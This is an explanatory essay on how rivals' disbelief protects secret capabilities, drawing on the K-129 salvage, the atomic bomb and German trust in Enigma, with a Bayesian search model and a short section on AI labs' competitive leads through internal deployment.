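# Secrets protected by rivals' disbelief, and whether disbelief could protect an AI lead

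## What does it mean for a secret to be protected by disbelief?

Disbelief protects a secret when rivals could discover it, or have even been warned of it, but do nothing because they think the feat behind it is impossible. An unknown person once left a note at the Soviet embassy in Washington warning that the Americans would try to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet Navy's leaders thought of K-129, a missile submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in 1968, but believed it lay far too deep for any salvage, let alone a secret one. In August 1974 the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) raised part of it while Soviet ships watched nearby. *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print* (Robarge, 2012) attributes the Soviet failure to act to the belief that such an operation was technically unfeasible.

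A secret is protected by disbelief when rivals have the information, or could easily get it, but don't act on it because they don't believe it. Ordinary secrecy instead keeps information from people who would act on it. Disbelief also differs from difficulty, where rivals try and fail, and from indifference, where they see that something can be done but don't want it.

A capability lead is the time during which one party can do something its rivals cannot. Its length depends on how hard the feat is and when rivals start working on it. When they start depends on their feasibility belief, the probability they assign to the feat being possible, and on their search, the effort they spend on finding the method or finding out whether someone else has it. A low feasibility belief can be reasonable. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* includes an estimate from about 1970 that gave the American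 salvage project itself only about a 10 percent chance of success.

### Existence and method

Most secret capabilities involve two secrets. The existence secret is that the capability exists, or is possible at all. The method secret is how its holder achieves it.

The atomic bomb shows that rivals can learn a feat is possible while much of the method stays secret. In *Loose Talk*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) writes that the destruction of Hiroshima let out "the biggest secret": such a bomb was possible, the United States had built one, and others with the same knowledge and resources could do so too. Hiroshima was a demonstration, an event that shows rivals the feat can be done, whether or not it shows how. The American government went on guarding much of the method. Days after the bombing it published the Smyth Report, an official history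 that set out the basic physics and the outline of the production work. Officials judged that everything in it was common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway, or was of no great use to a nation that wanted a bomb. In November 1945 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should keep secret their practical production methods, which they had developed "at enormous expense and on a gigantic scale". Many scientists disliked the idea of an "atomic secret". As Wellerstein recounts, they held that the weapon rested on facts of nature, which researchers in any nation could discover if they had the resources.

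Part of a method may also be tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully pass on in documents. Shapin connects it with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for Moscow, handed over much design information but seems to have known little about plutonium production. Even the part that fits on paper can be hard to convey between willing allies. In Farley's *Oral History Interview* (1983), Howard Campaigne, a mathematician who broke ciphers for the US Navy, recalled that his colleagues knew about the Bombe, the British machine for attacking the German Enigma cipher, but for a long time could not see how it could be effective. They had overlooked the diagonal board, a feature that Campaigne reckoned was worth a factor of 26. Americans who had visited England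 knew about the board but failed to get its importance across.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a parallel vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). He distinguishes a data hazard, where specific content such as a weapon blueprint creates the risk, from an idea hazard, where a general idea creates it even without detailed specifications. He notes that merely showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will replicate it. An attention hazard arises when drawing notice to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already in print.

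An existence secret is awkward to guard, because almost any answer to a question about it gives something away. After the war, physicists with no link to the weapons programme began to publish popular books and articles on how atomic bombs work. The US Atomic Energy Commission could not censor them without confirming that they contained real secrets, and approving them would seem to confirm their contents. "No comment" became its standard reply. When the CIA received a request for information about the submarine salvage, it similarly said it could "neither confirm nor deny" a connection with the salvage ship, the Glomar Explorer, and a court upheld that answer in 1976. Such replies are still called "Glomar responses", according to the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian*. Bostrom explains that this care is needed because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may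 conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it.

A government can also deliberately reveal that a weapon works while keeping secret how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could disclose just enough about a long-range anti-ship missile to convince others that it can hit ships at a given distance, while concealing the technical data. Conversely, some of the science behind a weapon can be public while scientists doubt that the weapon is feasible. The discovery of fission was public before the war, yet, as Shapin notes, many Allied and German scientists thought a fission weapon was either impossible or too great a drain on resources to pursue in wartime.

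### Four kinds of disbelief

Those doubting physicists did not all hold the same belief. Rivals may think that a feat is impossible for anyone, that it is possible but not for this opponent, or that it is possible but too costly for anyone to have done. They may also never have considered the question.

The Soviet admirals were among those who thought the feat impossible for anyone. This belief tends to survive hints, because people who are sure that something cannot happen will read a warning about it as a mistake or a trick, but a demonstration disproves it.

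People can believe that a particular opponent is incapable of a feat even after seeing it demonstrated, or after achieving it themselves. Many American politicians came close to this belief after 1945. They knew that a bomb was possible, but they believed that other countries could build one only if American secrets got out, and that vigilance could prevent this. Scientists told them how much was already in the open literature and how quickly Soviet scientists would work out the rest. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. However, the politicians' belief did not determine all American policy. In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, had ordered the creation of a system to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world, out of concern over Soviet weapons work. So even when some people in a rival state rule something out, others there may be preparing for it.

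Enigma is the best example of the judgement "possible, but too costly to have been done". At the end of the war, Allied teams went into Germany to find cipher documents and the people who had worked with them. Campaigne, who was on one of these teams, said they learned that the Germans knew well how Enigma could be broken. The Germans had concluded that it would take "a whole building full of equipment", and had not thought that really feasible. The US Navy had such a building, and about 800 people in the group that ran the machines. If Campaigne's recollection is right, the German specialists were roughly correct about the engineering but wrong about what their enemies were willing to build. He was speaking 38 years later and summarising what others had told the teams, so his account is better evidence of what the Germans broadly believed than of who believed it and when.

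Rivals who have never considered the question have no real belief about it. Bostrom's point about attention applies here. An adversary cannot examine every way of doing harm, so anything that singles out a promising one shortens his search. A secret is very well protected while rivals haven't thought to ask about it, but a single remark can end that protection. The note at the Soviet embassy may have had this effect. Nothing suggests that the admirals had considered an American salvage of K-129 before the note arrived, and afterwards they considered it and dismissed it.

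These four states of mind look the same from outside because each leads a rival to do nothing. Telling them apart requires documents or testimony from the rival's side, which usually appear only after the contest is over, if at all.

### Imitation and countermeasure

A rival can end an advantage by acquiring the same capability (imitation) or by making that capability useless (countermeasure). The Soviet Union answered the American bomb by building its own. It answered the submarine salvage with a countermeasure, which did not require learning to lift a submarine. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, after the press exposed the project, the Soviets assigned a ship to guard the site, and the White House cancelled further recovery.

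The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that depend on secrecy to work, as the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines them. The main worry with these assets is that an adversary will develop countermeasures. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) describe a choice between signalling a capability for political gain and hiding it to keep its value in war. They argue that states are more likely to signal when they doubt that the adversary could respond with countermeasures. An adversary's disbelief helps hide a weapon, but it also stops the weapon from deterring that adversary. As a commentary at War on the Rocks points out, a state that merely claims to have a secret weapon is unlikely to be believed, and if it proves the claim by a demonstration,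 the opponent can start work on a defence.

Disbelief can protect a secret against countermeasures or against imitation, but the rival has to be wrong about different things in each case. To avoid countermeasures, a code-breaker needs the victim not to suspect that this enemy is reading these messages now. To avoid imitation, a weapon-maker needs the competitor to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't build such a weapon itself or that the result wouldn't be worth the cost.

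Some kinds of disbelief therefore protect a code-breaker but do little for a weapon-maker. A victim who thinks that ciphers can be broken, but not by this enemy, will go on using the cipher, and the code-breaker is as safe as if the victim thought the feat impossible. But a competitor who thinks a weapon is possible, and that the other side can't build it, has strong reason to build it first. Doubts about cost also protect the two unequally. The German estimate protected the Allied code-breakers because it concerned what the Allies would spend. A competitor who decides that a weapon costs too much is judging its own budget, and that judgement can change with a new government, a war, or a fall in prices. Germans who knew in principle how to break Enigma could therefore keep using it, whereas a weapon-maker whose competitors know in principle how to build the weapon is protected mostly by the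 difficulty of the method.

Countermeasures to code-breaking also tend to be quicker than building a rival weapon. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb, with the help of espionage, while a cipher can be changed overnight. Campaigne described how the Germans, who had been changing the keys of a high-level teleprinter cipher once a month, suddenly began to change them every day. The British first thought the traffic had become impossible to read, but with redoubled effort and more of the electronic machines called Colossus, they were soon reading more of it than before. A routine tightening of procedure, whatever the German motive, had nearly ended the British advantage. Code-breakers therefore need their victim's disbelief to hold day after day, while a weapon-maker gains something even from a year or two of disbelief, since the competitor starts that much later.

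### Why the question matters for AI

If some forecasts are right, a late start by rivals could matter more in artificial intelligence (AI) than it did with the atomic bomb. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements by people who expect AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Among them is the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought that a lead of mere months could be decisive if progress became explosive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such an advantage may take a substantial lead, which may be hard to establish, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity if the gains came gradually. On either view, much depends on when rivals begin to respond, which depends partly on what they believe. Developers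 can withhold information from rivals through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before, or without, releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) includes the lack of public information among the possible strategic benefits of this practice. In 12 of the interview transcripts for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants suggested that releasing models able to automate AI research could speed up competitors. Internal deployment also hinders distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, because outsiders cannot collect the outputs. It hides evidence about one particular model, but it does not lower the probability that rivals already give to such a model being possible.

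## How does learning that something is possible change what a rival does?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that a scientist gains a great deal from knowing only that a problem has a solution. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) compared research with code-breaking, where the most useful thing to know is that a message is not gibberish. People who want to frustrate code-breakers sometimes mix meaningless messages in with the real ones. A scientist is likewise unsure at first whether his problem has an answer. Once he knows that it does, Wiener wrote in the 1954 edition, "He is already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer." Wiener therefore thought the only secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that it could be built.

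Wiener did not say how he arrived at fifty per cent, and he probably meant it as a figure of speech. He did estimate a different delay, from his own war work. The same type of integral equation came up in three military projects that secrecy kept apart, and solving it for all three took the equivalent of three independent discoveries. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more. Those researchers were already working on the problem and lacked only the method. A rival who does not believe the feat is possible has not started, so the delay can be far longer.

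### When is a search worth starting?

A simple model helps to show where the saving comes from. Each year a rival decides whether to spend that year searching for the method. Let p be its feasibility belief, r the chance that a year's search succeeds if the feat is possible, V the value of success and C the cost of a year's search. The rival searches if

p × r × V > C

If V = 100, C = 2 and r = 0.3, a year's search is worth 30p on average and costs 2, so the rival searches only if p is above 2/30, or about 6.7 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any historical case.

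A rival with p = 0.05 would spend 2 a year to gain 1.5 on average, so it never starts. Its reasoning is sound, but because it never searches, it never produces evidence that could correct its belief. If the feat is possible, the other side's capability lead lasts until news arrives from outside. A demonstration raises p to 1 and the expected gain to 30 a year, fifteen times the cost. The rival then starts, has a 30 per cent chance of success each year, and succeeds after 3.3 years on average (1/r).

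This protection can be weak. A belief of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19, and the threshold of 1/15 means odds of 1 to 14. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the feat is possible divided by its probability if the feat is impossible. A hint with a ratio of only 1.36 would start this rival searching, although one failed year would then stop it again. A rival that gives the feat one chance in a thousand would need evidence with a ratio of about 71.

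The same degree of disbelief protects a capability less if rivals would value it very highly. If the prize V is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 1/150, so the rival at p = 0.05 starts without any hint and gives up only after six failed years.

### When does a rival give up?

A rival with p = 0.3 starts searching straight away. If a year's search fails, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

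new p = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

With r = 0.3, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.7. The belief and the expected gain from one more year then fall as follows.

| Failed years so far | Feasibility belief | Expected gain from the next year (cost: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 1.4 |

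The rival gives up after the sixth failure. If the feat is possible, the chance of six failures in a row is 0.7 to the sixth power, so the rival abandons it about 12 per cent of the time. The sixth year of search is only just worth the money, so a rival whose belief began at 0.29 would stop after five failures and miss a feasible feat 17 per cent of the time. The rival needs to look only one year ahead, because failure can only lower its belief. If next year's search is not worth its cost, no later year's will be.

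After a demonstration, the same rival never gives up, because it assigns probability 1 to success being possible and no number of failures can lower that. It attributes each failure to bad luck.

However, the demonstration does little to this rival while it is still searching, because the rival was already working at full effort and its yearly chance of success stays at 30 per cent. In 88 per cent of cases it would have found the method within six years anyway. The demonstration helps it only by keeping it from quitting, or by bringing it back if it has quit. So the value of knowing that an answer exists depends on what the rival believed beforehand. The rival at 0.05 finds the method in 3.3 years with the demonstration and never finds it without. For the rival at 0.3, the demonstration usually makes no difference, as long as there is only one route to try and a fixed amount of effort to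 spend on it.

### How does a demonstration change where a rival looks?

A rival usually has several routes to choose from. Suppose there are ten, only one works, and the rival cannot tell them apart. If it spreads its effort evenly, the right route gets a tenth of the effort, and the yearly chance of success falls from 0.3, the chance with all its effort on that route, to 0.03. Success then takes about 33 years on average, compared with 3.3 years if a demonstration shows which route works. Trying the routes in turn, for a year each, only reduces the average to about 29 years.

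Many routes also make a rival less willing to start. With a yearly chance of 0.03, a year's search is worth only 3p, so searching is worthwhile only if p is above two thirds. A rival with p = 0.3 would search for six years if there were one route, but wouldn't search at all if there were ten.

A demonstration that reveals only the existence secret raises this rival's belief to 1 and makes the search worthwhile, but the search is still expected to take 33 years. Most demonstrations probably fall in between. One that rules out five of the ten routes cuts the expected time to about 17 years. Wiener expected scientists anywhere to need "merely a few years" once they knew that a bomb was possible, because able scientists and adequate laboratories were widely spread. By the arithmetic above, finishing that quickly also requires scientists to tell the promising routes from the others, either from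 what they already know or from what the demonstration reveals.

### What do rivals learn from one another?

In the model so far, a demonstration does the rival no harm, but in a race it also means that somebody else got there first. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied firms that are unsure of their hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that their research succeeds. When a competitor completes an intermediate stage, the firm becomes less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may not be as hard as it feared. Its response depends on which effect is larger. In some earlier models, which took feasibility for granted, the follower dropped out as soon as the leader was slightly ahead. Choi showed that the follower may speed up instead, as Hussain explains in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*.

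Under the search rule, whether a demonstration encourages or discourages a rival depends on what coming second is worth. After a demonstration p is 1, so the rival keeps searching if r times the remaining prize exceeds C. With the numbers above, coming second must be worth more than 6.7, a fifteenth of the full prize. If the winner takes everything, as with a perfect patent, the rival stops searching. A state that builds a weapon second still has the weapon, so a demonstration is much more likely to encourage a state.

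Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms decide how much to invest as well as whether to stay in the race. As time passes without success, the firms grow more pessimistic, cut their research and may leave. Hussain later found that, in a similar race, a firm's research effort exactly equals the effort it would make if it were sure of feasibility, multiplied by its current belief. A firm at p = 0.3 therefore makes 30 per cent of its full effort, and a demonstration more than triples its effort and its chance of success per year. Because the chance of success in Hussain's model rises with the square root of spending, the firm's spending goes up about elevenfold.

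The earlier conclusion that a demonstration does almost nothing to rivals who are already searching assumed fixed effort. If effort grows with confidence, a demonstration shortens the lead even against rivals who always thought the feat might be possible. However pessimistic Hussain's firms are at the start, they never stop altogether, and their research settles at a steady level in the long run. A minimum belief in feasibility matters again only if firms must pay a fixed cost to enter. For at least two firms to take part, they must then believe the probability of feasibility is at least three times the entry cost divided by the prize. With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 2, that is 6 per cent.

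Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, left out the race and kept the learning. Each player divides its effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that is either good for everybody or worthless for everybody. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, the standard picture for such choices.) Their examples are health authorities trying out a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. One player's success takes nothing from the others, and everyone sees everyone's results. While nobody succeeds, the common belief falls at the rate

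K × λ × p × (1 − p)

where K is the total effort of all players and λ is the success rate of a good option. The first breakthrough by any player takes the belief to 1.

When rivals give up therefore depends on how many attempts have failed in total, whoever made them. Suppose that three rivals start at p = 0.3, follow the search rule above and see one another's results. They give up after two years instead of six, having made the same six attempts between them, and they run the same 12 per cent risk of abandoning a feasible feat. Keller and colleagues prove more generally that, without a breakthrough, total effort depends only on the belief at which players start and the belief at which they stop. They also find that each player would rather leave the experiments to the others. If all players behave alike, they stop at the same belief as a single player would, however many of them there are.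 By this reasoning, many competitors who can see one another's failures may be no more likely to discover a method than one competitor working alone.

Keller and colleagues also show why a rational player may search for longer than the simple rule allows. In their model, a success reveals an option that keeps producing rewards, so the information is worth more than the first reward, and a lone player keeps experimenting even when the immediate return no longer covers the cost. A rival who hopes to build on a discovery for years would likewise search for more than six years.

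### What if the success is hidden?

In Keller and colleagues' model, every player sees every success, but a holder of a secret capability hides its own. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) points out that Choi's result also depends on successes being visible. In that paper's model, firms choose what to disclose, and after a certain time they stop revealing intermediate successes, so their rivals can no longer learn from them.

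Hiding a success can mislead rivals as well as deprive them of good news. Suppose that one of the three rivals succeeds in the first year, conceals it and appears to carry on as before. The other two take its silence for failure and still give up after two years. They have made only four attempts between them, so the chance that they abandon a feasible feat rises to 24 per cent. If they had watched only each other, they would have searched for three years, and the chance would have been 12 per cent.

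This works only on rivals who expect to see each other's successes. Anyone who knows that competitors hide their results should treat silence as weak evidence, and several models reflect this. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), companies race to develop a technology that may not be feasible. They cannot see a competitor's breakthrough at once, so a company can fall behind without noticing. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study a search in which the result of each attempt appears only after a fixed lag, so a searcher can learn nothing from the most recent silence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies a similar lag to AI firms, whose internal capabilities become visible to others only some time later.

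Rivals can often see each other's effort even when they cannot see the results. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in their survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, describe the case in which players observe each other's actions but not the outcomes as still largely unsolved. There is a partial answer for players who can never resume after quitting. They can treat a competitor's decision to continue as good news about what it has found, and its decision to quit as bad news. Moscarini and Squintani (2003), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, analyse two firms that each have a private hint about feasibility and can see only whether the other is still in the race. They find a "winner's curse", the danger that the firm that remains when the other leaves simply had the more encouraging hint.

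If the holder of a secret capability keeps spending heavily on a project that rivals think hopeless, they have reason to ask what it has found. Appearing to abandon the project strengthens their disbelief, but that pretence is hard to keep up if the capability needs large factories or many staff.

### Unknown difficulty and doubtful demonstrations

The search rule also assumes that rivals know r, which they seldom do. A few failures do little to show whether a feat is impossible or merely hard. If r were 0.05 instead of 0.3, a rival certain of feasibility would still search, but would need 20 years on average. If r were below 0.02, the search would not be worth its cost even at p = 1, so a demonstration that revealed only the existence secret would not lead a rival to begin. Rivals can also learn about r from a demonstration, as they do from a completed stage in Choi's race, provided they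 can find out how long the holder worked and what it spent.

Finally, rivals may not believe what they are shown. Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced that a single experiment had apparently produced energy from nuclear fusion at room temperature. According to Hussain, they had skipped verification because of rumours that a team in Italy was close to the same discovery. Researchers elsewhere rushed to repeat the experiment and mostly failed, and interest then fell away, though a few scientists carried on.

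The model produces a similar rise and fall. Suppose that an announcement is ten times as likely if the feat is possible as if it is not, since people sometimes announce things in error. The announcement raises the sceptic's belief from 0.05 to about 0.34. That is well above the threshold, so the sceptic starts searching, but unlike a rival who is certain, it can still lose confidence when its attempts fail. It gives up after six failed years, with a belief of about 0.06, almost back where it began. If the feat is possible, there is again a 12 per cent chance that the six-year search misses it.

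## Why did Germany keep trusting Enigma after it had evidence that the cipher was broken?

In late 1939 German investigators found proof that Polish codebreakers had been reading messages enciphered on Enigma, the machine that protected most of the German armed forces' secret radio traffic. The Germans made some changes but kept using the machine until they surrendered in May 1945. By then they had also received a warning from Washington, suffered a run of suspicious losses at sea, and seen one of their own officers work out a method of attack. German cryptographers took several of these signs seriously, but each time they found an explanation other than an enemy solving the cipher every day.

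### Why the settings looked like security

Germany adopted Enigma because its enemies had read its messages before. According to *How Mathematicians Helped Win WWII*, by the US National Security Agency (NSA), Germany lost many submarines in the First World War because its codes were weak, and Britain's reading of a secret German telegram helped bring the United States into the war. The German navy took up the machine in 1926 and the army soon followed, as the historian Ratcliff recounts in *Delusions of Intelligence*.

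When an operator pressed a key on Enigma, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotating wheels with scrambled internal wiring. A reflector sent it back through the wheels and plugboard by another path, lighting a lamp that showed the enciphered letter. The wheels moved as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. The recipient needed a machine with the same settings. An army operator placed three of five wheels in a given order (60 possibilities) and turned each to one of 26 positions (17,576 possibilities). With ten cables, the plugboard could be set up in 150,738,274,937,250 ways, according to ScienceBlogs' *New improvements in Enigma cryptanalysis* (2017). Together, these choices give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, and an enemy who tried a million every second would need about five million years to try them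 all. Walter Fricke, a mathematician in the armed forces' cipher department, said after the war that the plugboard was "the real safeguard".

However, a codebreaker can find the settings without trying them all. The Allies usually began with a crib, a stretch of plain text they could guess, such as a routine weather report. If the wheels are in the wrong position, the guessed text usually implies contradictory plug connections, such as A being paired with both F and K. A machine can therefore reject the position without running through the plugboard settings. That leaves just over a million combinations of wheel order and position, which the electromechanical Bombes could search. Enigma's security therefore depended on whether an enemy could guess enough text and would build enough machines.

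### The Polish disclosure to Britain

In 1932, long before the war, Poland hired three mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, to work on Enigma. As Weierud and Zabell (2019) recount in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, Rejewski took only a few months to spot a flaw that the Germans missed for nearly a decade. At the start of each message the operator sent his chosen three-letter setting, enciphered twice in a row, so the first and fourth letters of the result stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Across many messages from the same day, these pairs formed a pattern that depended on the wheels. Using this pattern and some documents from a spy, the Poles reconstructed the wiring of the wheels, built copies of Enigma and linked sets of wheels into the first bombes.

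In July 1939, with a German attack threatening, the Poles explained to the British and the French how they had broken Enigma and gave them copies of the machine. This demonstration to allies disclosed both the existence secret and the method secret. The British had been recruiting academics for codebreaking for more than a year, so they were not starting from disbelief, but they had not worked out the army's Enigma. In the search model, the Poles raised the British feasibility belief to 1 and removed most of the wrong routes, and the second probably saved more time. The British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park broke the main German air force key in early 1940. Chaisson, writing for Warfare History Network, dates the first working British Bombe to August 1940 and says that more than 200 followed.

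Nobody can tell how long the British would have needed if they had learned only that the Poles had broken Enigma. Germany is a rough comparison, because about three months later it learned of the Polish success but not the method. Germany wanted to protect the cipher rather than break it, but its experts also had to work out what the Poles had done.

### The first inquiry

Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a top-secret article that the NSA declassified in 2007, is the fullest account of the German inquiries. "Wicher", Polish for "storm", was the cover name of the Polish work. Meyer relied largely on what German cryptographers told Allied interrogators after the war, and their accounts often conflict.

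After Germany conquered Poland, the Germans caught Polish codebreaking staff in occupied Czechoslovakia, along with secret papers containing decrypted German messages. Other papers showed that the Warsaw bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually high salaries. The prisoners said that they had broken Enigma, but they were officers too senior to explain how. The young mathematicians who could have explained had escaped or were never questioned.

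German specialists then looked for the weakness themselves and correctly identified it as the double encipherment of the message setting. They calculated that exploiting it would take either a special machine or a long run on punched-card equipment. One of them said "it appeared doubtful that the Poles had carried out so great a task", but the Poles had built the special machine.

In 1940, as a precaution, the Germans stopped having operators encipher message settings twice. By Meyer's account, they also raised the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten. This multiplied the number of plugboard settings by about 1,500, but gave much less protection than that figure suggests against an enemy who used cribs instead of trying plugboards one by one. The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946) reported that the Germans blamed the old procedure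 for the Polish success, which was partly right, and stopped worrying because they had already replaced it. After that, any new evidence about the Poles seemed to concern a system no longer in use.

Some of the evidence never reached the people who could have used it. The captured papers went to an army officer, Captain Kempe, who was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, the head of codebreaking in the armed forces' cipher department. Kempe kept the papers and told Fenner only that they showed Enigma had been broken. Even after the war, Fenner, who had helped develop the plugboard, was unwilling to accept the Polish success as fact. He thought the Poles might occasionally have read messages "in depth" (several messages enciphered with the same settings, which a codebreaker can line up and compare), but not whole series of messages. Other German cryptanalysts thought the Poles had succeeded because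 careless use of the machine produced messages in depth, not because of the old procedure for message settings.

When France fell in 1940, the Germans searched for traces of French work on Enigma. They found French naval files showing that British experts had come to help with the German navy's version and that neither country had succeeded. The files were genuine but out of date. Interrogations continued through the war, and in 1943 or 1944 two Polish officers in a Hamburg prison camp confirmed that their bureau had read the German army's Enigma for several years before 1939. They said a German change had stopped this, but they did not know which change or when. The interrogator, Dr Pietsch, brought back a vague story, and his colleagues concluded that the danger was over.

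### The army's estimate and the navy's warning

The army's cipher section kept studying Enigma, and *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) reproduces its monthly entries. In May 1943 its researchers considered how an enemy might solve Enigma from messages in depth. They put the chance of an easy solution below 1 per cent unless there were more than 100,000 letters on the same key. They judged that lining up the messages would take too much time and labour to be worthwhile with Germany's existing punched-card machines or a new device then in development. They were still investigating how far this judgement would change if the enemy had a significant lead in deciphering machines.

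This was the right question, and the Germans already had part of the answer. An Allied prisoner in North Africa had told them that the British and Americans were working with a very large joint "park" of punched-card machines. Meyer thinks the word came from Bletchley Park. Nobody followed up the interrogation, although two leading cryptographers, Fricke and Erich Hüttenhain, still remembered it after the war. In July 1943 the army section discussed a method that the armed forces' cipher department had devised for solving the plugboard Enigma, and judged it possible in theory but hardly practical.

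The navy had its own evidence that summer. On 10 August 1943 it received a report through Switzerland from a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department. The report said that the Americans had been deciphering orders to German submarines (U-boats) for several months and were reading all of them. At about the same time, the navy checked its meeting points at sea and found that Allied forces had visited every one within a few days in early August, a marked change from before.

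*Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014) reports that the naval security service replied that continuous reading of its messages was out of the question. The service thought that the enemy might have taken cipher papers from a sinking U-boat, and it ordered the boats to change their settings with the keyword "Andromeda". Under such a scheme, each boat used a secret word to shift the wheel order, wheel settings and plug connections of the current key by fixed amounts. According to a British history of the naval codebreaking, an enemy who had captured the key would have to try 208 combinations, from 8 wheel orders and 26 sets of plug connections. A completely unknown key had 336 possible wheel orders and about 140 trillion plugboard settings. The measure was therefore weak even against the theft that the Germans suspected. It gave almost no extra protection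 against codebreakers who worked out each key from the messages, because the altered key was no harder to find than the original.

Meyer writes that the navy left the matter unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason. It eventually conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but insisted that this was possible only with captured or betrayed cipher material. The radar explanation was reasonable, since Allied radar was good and was helping to sink U-boats. At his trial in Nuremberg, Admiral Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, still blamed radar for their losses.

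The Army Security Agency said in 1946 that German agents had never given even a hint of the Allied success. That is wrong if the naval record of the Washington report is genuine, as Meyer's article and the text of the warning indicate. The Agency's wider claim that Germany never learned the truth is easier to defend.

No office saw all the evidence. Meyer says that the navy apparently did not know about the Polish decrypts, although naval representatives sat in on some interrogations of Polish prisoners. The armed forces' cipher department did not know about the Washington report, because a 1940 directive from Hitler restricted the sharing of secrets. Bayes' rule shows how much dividing the evidence could matter. Suppose an office thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy is reading its messages, and each independent clue is five times as likely if this is true. One clue raises the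 probability to about 21 per cent, two raise it to 57 per cent and three to 87 per cent, so three moderate clues can justify replacing a cipher even when no single one does. The navy had two clues, the agent's report and the visited meeting points, while the other cryptographers had a third, the Polish affair.

### What the Germans worked out in 1944

In March 1944 the Allies sank the German tanker Brake at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without a cover story good enough to explain how they had found it. Meyer says the sinking set off a crisis over naval ciphers and led to separate settings for each U-boat. On 10 July 1944 the navy's security service reported that an enemy could conceivably solve naval Enigma, but only with an "extraordinary" outlay on machinery. Its specialists could imagine a suitable machine, but they had none available or planned and did not think the question important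 enough to justify building one. They seem to have judged what the enemy would spend partly by what they were prepared to spend themselves.

In the same year the navy asked Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to study Enigma's security. He later told Allied interrogators that he had known nothing about the machine when he started. Within months he showed that a crib (a stretch of known or guessed plaintext) of 25 letters was enough to find the key. Meyer gives the length as 50 letters, but the Army Security Agency, which quotes Frowein's interrogation, gives 25. Frowein had a hand method and a plan for mechanising it. Against the army's three-wheel machine, an enemy could prepare a catalogue of 70,000 punched cards once and reuse it while the machine stayed in service. The first sorting would take 200 machine-hours, the second 8, and later ones less. The Agency estimated that ten sorting machines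 could test one crib in a day.

Frowein's plan was slower than the Bombes but far cheaper than the extraordinary machinery envisaged in the July report. The navy gave him a medal and ordered changes to the wheels, but too late to matter much. The Agency found no sign that his results worried the cryptographers of the army or the armed forces, and suggested that those cryptographers may have doubted that an enemy could obtain the necessary cribs. They could not judge this well, because the services did not let them examine real German messages and they assumed that operators followed the rules. In practice, operators sent stereotyped messages and often repeated the same text on several networks, which gave Bletchley Park its cribs.

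The army's own researchers were also becoming less confident. In May 1944 they found that an enemy with a large set of auxiliary machines could reconstruct the day's key from four messages in depth of about 250 letters each. On 25 August the armed forces' cipher department wrote that army Enigma could possibly be solved with considerable machinery, though it still thought the navy's four-wheel version would take too long to solve for the results to be useful. So by the last year of the war, some German experts accepted that the cipher could be broken but doubted whether the enemy had made the effort, the same doubt that Campaigne heard about after the war.

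### How the Allies kept doubt from hardening

The Allies tried to give any German who investigated a loss another explanation for it. Before attacking Rommel's supply ships or a U-boat located from decrypts, they usually sent an aircraft to sight the target. An attack after a sighting was nearly as likely if Enigma was secure as if it was not (in Bayesian terms, its evidence ratio was close to 1), so a crew that had seen the plane had little reason to suspect the cipher. After March 1944 the German navy tightened its ciphers because it could find no such explanation for the loss of the Brake.

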